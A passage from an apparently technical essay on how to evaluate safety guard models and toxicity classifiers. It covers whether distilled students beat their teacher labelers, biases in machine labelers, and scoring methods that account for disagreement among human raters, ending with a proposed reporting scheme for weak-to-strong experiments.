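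WildGuard's leads on prompts depend on its training data. Rao and colleagues retrained it several times, leaving out one source each time. Without the disguised synthetic prompts, its score on disguised test prompts fell to 77.1, below GPT-4's. Without the 1,888 prompts from real conversations, it fell behind GPT-4 on ToxicChat (60.5) and OpenAI Moderation (69.8). Without the human-written prompts, some of which came from the training portion of Aegis, its Aegis score fell to 79.4, also below GPT-4's. The choice of base model mattered much less. Guards built on six base models scored between 84.2 and 85.5 on the disguised prompts, all above GPT-4.

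WildGuard's advantage therefore seems to come largely from training on texts like those in each test. That advantage is useful to a company whose users write similar prompts, but it is weaker evidence that WildGuard would classify unfamiliar text better than GPT-4. The 1,888 real prompts also had labels from a different supervisor, so their effect could come from the labels as well as the texts.

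The Qwen3Guard results suggest that ToxicChat's labels tend to be lenient on controversial prompts and Aegis's tend to be strict. WildGuard outperforms GPT-4 on both, so its advantage on prompts probably doesn't come from simply being more lenient or more strict. But GPT-4 leads on other tests, so if each test set counts as one interpretation of harm, neither model surpasses the other under all of them.

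The same results include a guard model that HarmBench's developers trained to agree with GPT-4. It scored higher than GPT-4 on HarmBench responses (87.0 to 86.1) but much lower on XSTest responses (72.0 to 91.3). A guard model can therefore outperform its labeler on a familiar benchmark and still fall far below it on another.

### Later guards and their teachers

Reports on newer guards often emphasize comparisons with other guards. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports that a guard with 0.6 billion parameters outscored several larger ones on prompts. Beating larger guards doesn't show that a model has beaten its own teacher. The result can also depend heavily on the rival's settings. On one multilingual set of prompts, the smallest Qwen3Guard scored 75.5 in strict mode and 41.7 in loose mode.

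In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues at Meta (2024) shrank a model to 1.1 billion parameters and trained it to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. On English text, the student's F1 was 0.904, compared with 0.939 for the teacher and 0.805 for GPT-4. The test set was Meta's own and GPT-4 was not trained on it, so the student's lead over GPT-4 may partly reflect familiarity with Meta's policy. The student trailed its teacher in every language except Italian, where its F1 was 0.897 compared with the teacher's 0.873, but it raised false alarms almost three times as often. The paper gives the same Italian figures for another model, so they may be a copying error.

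In August 2026, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues published a more careful comparison in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. To build guards that run on an ordinary processor, they trained a range of small students on about 97,000 prompts labeled by a teacher, Llama Guard 3, with corrections for two known blind spots. They took the test labels from existing benchmarks. If the teacher had labeled the test set, they explain, every score would measure agreement with the teacher, and the gap between teacher and student would be undefined. They did use the test set to choose the teacher from several candidates, which may slightly inflate the teacher's score.

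In the table, macro-F1 is the average F1 over seven categories of harm.

| Model | Parameters | Macro-F1, standard prompts | Macro-F1, adversarial prompts | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 | 0.588 | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 0.503 | 0.568 | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 0.500 | 0.618 | 77.1% | 10.3% |

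The DistilBERT student outscored its teacher on adversarial prompts, but da Cruz Filho and colleagues say only that it matched the teacher, because the confidence intervals overlap. That is cautious, since all the models judged the same prompts and an interval for the difference itself might have excluded zero. The false alarms are a stronger reason to doubt that the student is better. It blocked 201 more of the 5,761 harmful prompts than its teacher did, but also 33 more of the 600 harmless ones, so it may simply flag prompts more readily.

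The Qwen student has the opposite profile. The paper presents its low rate of false alarms as an improvement over both the 8-billion-parameter main teacher and a smaller Llama Guard that served as a backup labeler, but the intervals support this only for the smaller model. The student wrongly flagged 6 fewer of the 600 harmless prompts than the main teacher did, and it let through 163 more harmful ones. Neither student in the table beat the teacher at both blocking harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones.

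These scores also depend on how the researchers mapped the teacher's harm categories and those of the source benchmarks onto their own seven. They dropped the 441 of 6,802 test items that fit none of them. Nobody measured how well the mapped labels match human judgment. The teacher and the students both failed on the "harmful advice" category, with an F1 of roughly 0.20 on the full test. The researchers blame their definition of the category, which was broader than the one in the public standard they started from.

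da Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that a mapping error would affect every model alike and leave their order unchanged. That holds only if the models make the same mistakes on the mislabeled items. A student that happened to share the mapping's interpretation of "harmful advice" would gain on its teacher without judging harm any better.

### Machine labelers with a consistent lean

Some models that label data are consistently biased in one direction, and models trained on their labels can learn that bias. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties. People and language models judged whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and if so, whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. An expert independently labeled 120 comments and agreed with the crowd's majority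 label on 88.3% of them, but with a large Qwen model's label on 75.8%. Of the expert's 29 disagreements with Qwen, 26 were over comments that Qwen called anti-immigrant and the expert did not.

The expert's notes suggest two causes. Sometimes Qwen assumed a reference to immigrants that the text did not support, which is an ordinary mistake. In other cases it treated support for a restrictive immigration policy as hostility toward immigrants, which may be a different reading. The researchers had tried a broader, single-question prompt under which calls for stricter borders counted as anti-immigrant. A student that dropped these flags would match the expert better, but a platform using the broader definition would consider the change a loss.

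Classifiers trained on Qwen's labels picked up its tendency to label content harmful. Judged against the crowd's majority label, they made about 3.2 false alarms for every miss, compared with 2.1 for classifiers trained on human labels. They also assigned higher confidence to their mistakes, so a moderation team that reviewed only low-confidence decisions would catch fewer of those mistakes.

This kind of lean isn't inevitable. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had almost the same balance of errors as those trained on human labels. Trained on more than six times as many labels, they also beat the human-trained classifiers on three of four base models. That result does not establish that any classifier beat GPT-5.2 itself, because it only compares classifiers trained on different labelers' work. Human raters can lean too. One of the six crowd raters called 37% of the comments in the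 main round anti-immigrant, while the others ranged from 16% to 29%.

Other studies also find that models flag more than people do. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to relabel an existing hate speech dataset. The model marked 748 texts as hate that people had not, and did not mark 270 that people had.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, October 2026) traced much of one model's over-flagging to the word "you". The study used 1.25 million news comments. Of those the crowd considered non-toxic, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of the comments with no "you" or similar word and 51% of the comments with four or more. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". All seven language models in the study over-flagged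 "you" in these comments.

It is hard to imagine a defensible policy that forbids recommending an article to someone. Labeling such a recommendation harmful is a mistake that a student model could correct, and doing so would raise its score on human test labels. But the student could also learn the mistake easily, because the cue is simple and consistent. If a language model that makes the same mistake had supplied or revised the test labels, a student that avoided it would lose points.

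Overall agreement doesn't reveal a bias like this. Yue had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and compared its labels with those of another model, Gemma, with both models flagging as many comments as the crowd did. Haiku agreed more with the crowd, with a kappa of 0.31 compared with Gemma's 0.26. Yet toxicity rose deeper in a reply thread according to Haiku's labels, while it fell according to the crowd's and Gemma's. Yue proposes having people label a sample of comments drawn with known probabilities, including comments that the model labeled correctly. In simulations, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

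### What a trustworthy claim would report

A developer who says that a guard model outperforms its labeler should state which labels came from which model and what instructions that model had. The developer should also test the labeler with the same written policy that the human raters used, because a labeler without the policy can score lower for that reason alone.

The test labels should come from people who haven't seen the labeling model's answers. If the developer rechecks labels afterward, it should include a random sample of items on which the labeling model and the human raters agreed. The developer should keep items without a majority label available, along with their votes, so that others can check whether counting them differently changes the result. Some of the test texts should come from sources that the guard model did not train on.

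The results should give misses and false alarms separately, with a confidence interval for the difference between the models. The raters' votes on the prompts where the guard and the labeler differ would be most informative. Suppose the two differ on 120 of 1,000 prompts, and the gold label matches the guard on 80 and the labeler on 40. If the raters were unanimous on 60 of those 120 prompts and agreed with the guard on 44 of the 60, the guard probably applies the policy better. If the unanimous prompts split 30 to 30, the guard's entire lead comes from prompts on which the raters disagreed.

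## Ways of scoring that do not need a single gold label

If three of five raters call a comment toxic and the majority vote becomes the gold label, a model that flags the comment gets full credit, as it would if all five had agreed. Other scoring methods keep each rater's answer or use a separate set of labels for each policy. These methods need more labels than a majority vote does, and someone still has to decide whose answers count.

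### Scoring against each rater

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) scores a model against each rater's *primary label*, the answer that rater would give most often if they judged the same text many times with no memory of earlier answers. Some ratings are slips, and a model would unfairly lose credit for failing to reproduce them if an evaluator only counted how many individual ratings it matched.

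The researchers start by estimating how often raters depart from their primary labels, using texts that the same person rated twice. If a rater departs with probability *p* each time, two answers to a yes-or-no question differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In one group of comments from Jigsaw's toxicity dataset, 29.1% of repeated ratings differed, so *p* was about 0.176. Few raters saw any comment more than twice, so they pooled comments on which raters were about equally divided.

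The next step corrects the observed split on each comment:

corrected share = (observed share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*)

If 60% of raters called a comment toxic, the corrected share is about 65%. Slips pull a split toward 50–50, and the correction reverses this. If the minority is no larger than *p*, the method treats the raters as unanimous. (The paper's example gives 54% toxic and 28% non-toxic, which doesn't follow from its formula. The paper then drops the remaining 18%, which leaves nearly the same 65–35 split.) The researchers then draw ten labels per comment at random from the corrected split and score the model against all of them with a standard measure.

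The Jigsaw dataset has 1.8 million comments with 4 to 10 raters each. A model that always gave the majority verdict would score perfectly against majority labels. Against primary labels, its precision was 0.774, meaning that about 23% of the opinions on comments it flagged were that the comment was fine. Its recall was 0.494, meaning that about half of all "toxic" opinions were about comments it didn't flag. A real classifier's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against primary labels. On a task about word meanings, a majority-copying model still had an accuracy of 99.7%, so the method doesn't lower scores sharply on every task.

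Gordon and colleagues describe the majority-copying model's scores as the highest any classifier could reach. This is true of accuracy but not of recall, since a model that flagged everything would have a recall of 1. The real classifier's recall, 0.499, was already slightly higher than the majority-copying model's.

The correction is also only partial. In 2,662 cases, a rater had labeled the same comment at least three times, so the researchers could take that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. Correcting the ordinary ratings moved the accuracy score only 27% of the way toward the value based on those answers. Datasets without repeated ratings need a rougher estimate of *p*, based on how well other people's answers predict each rater's. On the Jigsaw data, this estimate put the majority-copying model's recall at 0.623 instead of 0.494.

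In a weak-to-strong comparison, this score reduces the advantage of agreeing with the majority but doesn't remove it. If 65% of raters object to a comment, a student that flags it scores 0.65 and a supervisor that doesn't scores 0.35. The student leads by 0.30 on that comment, instead of by 1 with a single majority label, even if it has learned only what most people think.

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) predicts how each rater would label a comment, in order to find the Reddit moderation cases that need more than one moderator. On a dataset of 107,620 comments with five ratings each, the model's accuracy was 0.819 against individual ratings and 0.869 against the majority labels of the same comments. It predicted each majority label by taking a vote of its predictions for the five raters.

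Despite the five-point drop, the model improved more on a baseline of never flagging anything when it predicted individual ratings than when it predicted majority labels. Only 21% of the majority labels were "toxic", compared with 29% of the individual ratings, so that baseline would have matched about 79% of the majority labels and 71% of the ratings. Raters also split three to two on 30% of the comments, so one verdict per comment could have matched at most 88% of the ratings. Predicting each person separately avoids that limit, but a moderation system that must give one verdict can't.

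### Choosing whose verdict counts

When raters disagree, the person deploying a classifier can specify which of them it should follow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for this, built using the same 107,620 comments, whose 17,280 raters had reported their gender, race, politics and other traits.

The user fills twelve jury seats by naming traits, such as six women and six men. A model then predicts how every rater in the dataset would score a new comment, using the text and the rater's traits and earlier ratings. The system draws many juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each, and reports the median of those averages. It also shows how often other juries with the same makeup would reach a different verdict, and can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

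On a scale from 0 to 4, the jury model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives each comment one score. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the jury model's errors were 0.65 and 0.62. A version of the jury model given the raters' traits but not their identities had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individual raters. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that background explains little about how someone rates a prompt.

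The researchers also tested predictions of group averages on 550 comments that ten people had rated. The jury model's error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier.

Eighteen online moderators then designed juries for an imaginary platform, and the researchers could analyze 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's raters. The juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Some of those differences may come from the more accurate model rather than the choice of jurors, because the comparison changed both.

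Evaluators could treat each jury's verdict as one interpretation of what counts as harmful, and check whether a student beats its supervisor under several of them. Real ratings from the people concerned would be better than predicted ones, because a student could score higher by sharing the mistakes of the model that predicts the jury's ratings.

### Letting raters accept more than one answer

Some raters find both answers reasonable, but the form lets them pick only one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this forced choice with a *response set*, in which a rater marks every answer they find acceptable. The paper is about how to check an automated judge, a language model that rates other models' outputs in place of people.

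Suppose 30 of 100 raters accept only "toxic" for a comment, 30 accept only "not toxic", and 40 accept both. If those 40 choose "not toxic" whenever they have to pick, the forced-choice result is 30% toxic. A judge with the same view of the comment that picks "toxic" whenever it accepts both would answer "toxic" 70% of the time and appear to disagree with the raters. Response sets, which record every answer a rater accepts, would show that 70% of the raters accept each answer.

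Standard validation often uses the *hit rate*, the share of items on which the judge's answer matches the gold label, or kappa. *KL divergence* compares spreads of answers instead. It is zero when the judge gives each answer as often as the raters do, and it grows as the two spreads move apart. Guerdan and colleagues add two measures of how useful a judge would be in practice. Both depend on a cutoff, such as flagging a text if at least half of the raters accept "toxic":

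decision consistency = share of texts that the judge and the raters place on the same side of the cutoff

estimation bias = share of texts the judge flags − share the raters flag

A judge that wrongly flags ten texts and wrongly passes ten others has no estimation bias, because the errors cancel out. It could estimate how common toxicity is, but as a filter it would still misclassify those twenty texts.

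Across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges chosen by standard validation performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported 34% for five models that rated toxicity. Both figures are maximums, so the typical loss could be much smaller. The comparison also uses the spread of response sets as its target, which favors judges chosen by that spread.

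Response sets quantify what counts as a reasonable answer, which the 2024 framework by Guerdan and colleagues left to the evaluator. However, most existing datasets contain only forced choices. To convert them, researchers need new ratings that show how often people who pick one answer would also accept the other.

### Separate results for agreed and disputed items

Evaluators who have only ordinary gold labels can still separate the texts on which raters agree from the disputed ones. Guerdan and colleagues used such a split in 2024 to bound a model's score. Suppose a student matches 84% of the gold labels overall, and 90% on the 70% of texts that raters agree about. Some of its misses on the disputed texts may be acceptable answers, so between 84% and 93% of all its answers are acceptable. An evaluator who knew that 30% of the texts were disputed, but not which ones, could only narrow the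 range to between 84% and 100%.

*Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) reported separate results for six models that process text and video. Human annotators had answered five questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all related to a state election in Saxony. The annotators largely agreed on whether a post was political and whether it concerned Saxony. They agreed less on whether it was intolerant and on two questions about the kind of entertainment it offered.

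The researchers scored the models against majority labels on the questions annotators agreed on. For the disputed questions, they ran each model five times and compared its share of "yes" answers with the annotators' share. One measure was the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the two shares. The table shows one question of each kind.

| Model | F1 on "concerns Saxony" (higher is better) | Brier score on "intolerant" (lower is better) |
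|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 3B | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 7B | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, 72B | 0.84 | 0.20 |

The medium-sized model in each family came closest to the annotators' split on intolerance. The largest Gemma model had a Brier score above 0.25, so it would have done better by answering 50% for every post, which can never score above 0.25. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that larger models do best where people agree, while medium-sized ones often capture disagreement better. The evidence is mixed. The 12B Gemma model also matched or beat the 27B one on the questions where annotators agreed, and the largest Qwen model had the best scores in its family on both entertainment questions.

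The study divides questions, not posts, so the results on intolerance include any posts that everyone judged the same way. A weak-to-strong evaluation needs to divide the texts.

Disagreement among raters isn't a reliable guide to which decisions need a human check. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, distinguishes it from *decision risk*, the expected cost of acting automatically. If a share *h* of raters call a comment toxic, the costs are:

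leaving it up = *h* × cost of missed harm

removing it = (1 − *h*) × cost of a wrongful removal

sending it to a person = a fixed cost

Suppose the penalty is 5 for missed harm, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.6 for human review. If a comment divides raters evenly, the expected penalty is 2.5 for leaving it up and 0.5 for removing it, so automatic removal has the lowest penalty. If only 15% of raters call a comment toxic, the expected penalty is 0.75 for leaving it up and 0.85 for removing it, so human review has the lowest penalty even though 85% of raters agree.

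Yadav tested a cheap commercial classifier on 142,658 comments, a sample that deliberately overrepresented disputed ones. The classifier's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the quarter of comments with the most disagreement, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.46, where chance is 0.5. Using the uncertainty in its answers to narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, raised this to 0.75. However, the original confidence better predicted which automatic decisions would have bad consequences.

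The gain from narrower questions was much smaller on a subset of 435 comments (0.61 against 0.56), and specialized toxicity classifiers didn't benefit at all. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a student is unsure about the same texts that people dispute. They need human ratings or explicit policies to identify contested texts.

### A reporting scheme for weak-to-strong experiments

These methods suggest what a weak-to-strong experiment on harm could report in place of a single PGR:

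- PGR on uncontested texts, meaning those that all the chosen policies label alike
- PGR under each named policy, with a separate ceiling model trained on that policy's labels
- the student's lead over its supervisor under each policy, with a confidence interval, and whether the student surpasses the supervisor under all of them
- the share of raters' primary labels that each model matches

Such a report would show that the student in the two-reading example had become better at recognizing agreed cases of harm and had also moved toward the strict policy.

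A study of this kind could use 10,000 comments and chatbot prompts, sampled to include many borderline texts. The researchers would write three policies and publish them before scoring any model. One could forbid all insults, another could tolerate mild ones, and the third could make exceptions for quotation and satire. A different group of trained raters would apply each policy, so that nobody mixes up the rules. A broader group would give their own opinions on some of the test texts, marking every answer they found acceptable and the one they preferred.

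| Labels | Texts | Judgments per text | Total judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels under three policies | 8,000 | 3 (one per policy) | 24,000 |
| Test labels under three policies | 2,000 | 15 (five per policy) | 30,000 |
| Personal opinions | 500 of the test texts | 20 | 10,000 |
| Repeated opinions, a month later | 50 of those texts | 20 | 1,000 |

The researchers would run the standard weak-to-strong experiment once for each policy. They would then score all three supervisors and all three students under every policy, using the ceiling model that matches the policy. They could also use the same test set to score an off-the-shelf supervisor prompted with each policy in turn.

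Another useful comparison is a student trained on the policy's labels with random errors added at the supervisor's error rate. If this student outperforms the ordinary student by a wide margin, the supervisor's mistakes probably follow a pattern that the ordinary student has copied.

A student that scores higher than its supervisor only under the policy the supervisor was taught has learned that policy better than the supervisor did. If the student scores higher only under a different policy, it has probably come to interpret harm differently. When the two disagree on 400 of the 2,000 test texts, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about one percentage point, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. The researchers should also repeat the training several times, because results vary between runs.

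If the uncontested texts are so easy that the supervisor scores almost as well as the ceiling model, the lead in points is more informative than PGR.

### Cost, prejudice and the need to decide

The study would need 65,000 judgments, which would take about 540 hours at 30 seconds each, plus time to train the raters. Labeling the same texts under one policy would take 18,000 judgments. That difference is large for a small research group, but Tonneau and colleagues' annotators made about 1.6 million judgments. DICES could supply personal opinions on 350 conversations, but not repeated opinions.

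Researchers can save money by adding raters only where a model predicts disagreement. In simulations by Koshy and colleagues, sending a third of the toxicity comments to several raters made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset based on a real Reddit rule, similar consistency required sending 60% of the comments. Evaluators who use this method should also add raters to a random sample of the remaining texts, because disagreements the model failed to predict would otherwise be counted as agreement.

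Small panels hide disputes too. If 30% of people disagree with the majority about a text, five randomly chosen raters will be unanimous about 17% of the time, and three raters about 37% of the time. With 20 raters this almost never happens, but the estimated share of people who disagree can still easily be off by ten percentage points.

More ratings won't separate opinion from prejudice or carelessness. A rater who reliably flags comments written in a dialect they dislike has a stable primary label, and so does one who always judges the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. The disagreement deconvolution would count both labels as opinions. Choosing a jury by gender, race and politics doesn't solve this either, because those traits don't identify careless or prejudiced people. A written policy at least gives researchers grounds for rejecting labels that break its rules, which is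 a reason to base the main comparison on policies and use personal opinions as a supplement. The policy itself can be prejudiced, though, and raters' objections may help its writers discover this.

A moderation system also has to leave a comment up or take it down, no matter how divided people are. It can send some cases to a panel, but one moderator told Koshy and colleagues that an answer after three days comes too late to matter. A company can make these decisions by its own policy. Still, a guard model's scores under other policies would help the company predict which decisions users will contest and whether the guard will need retraining if the policy changes.
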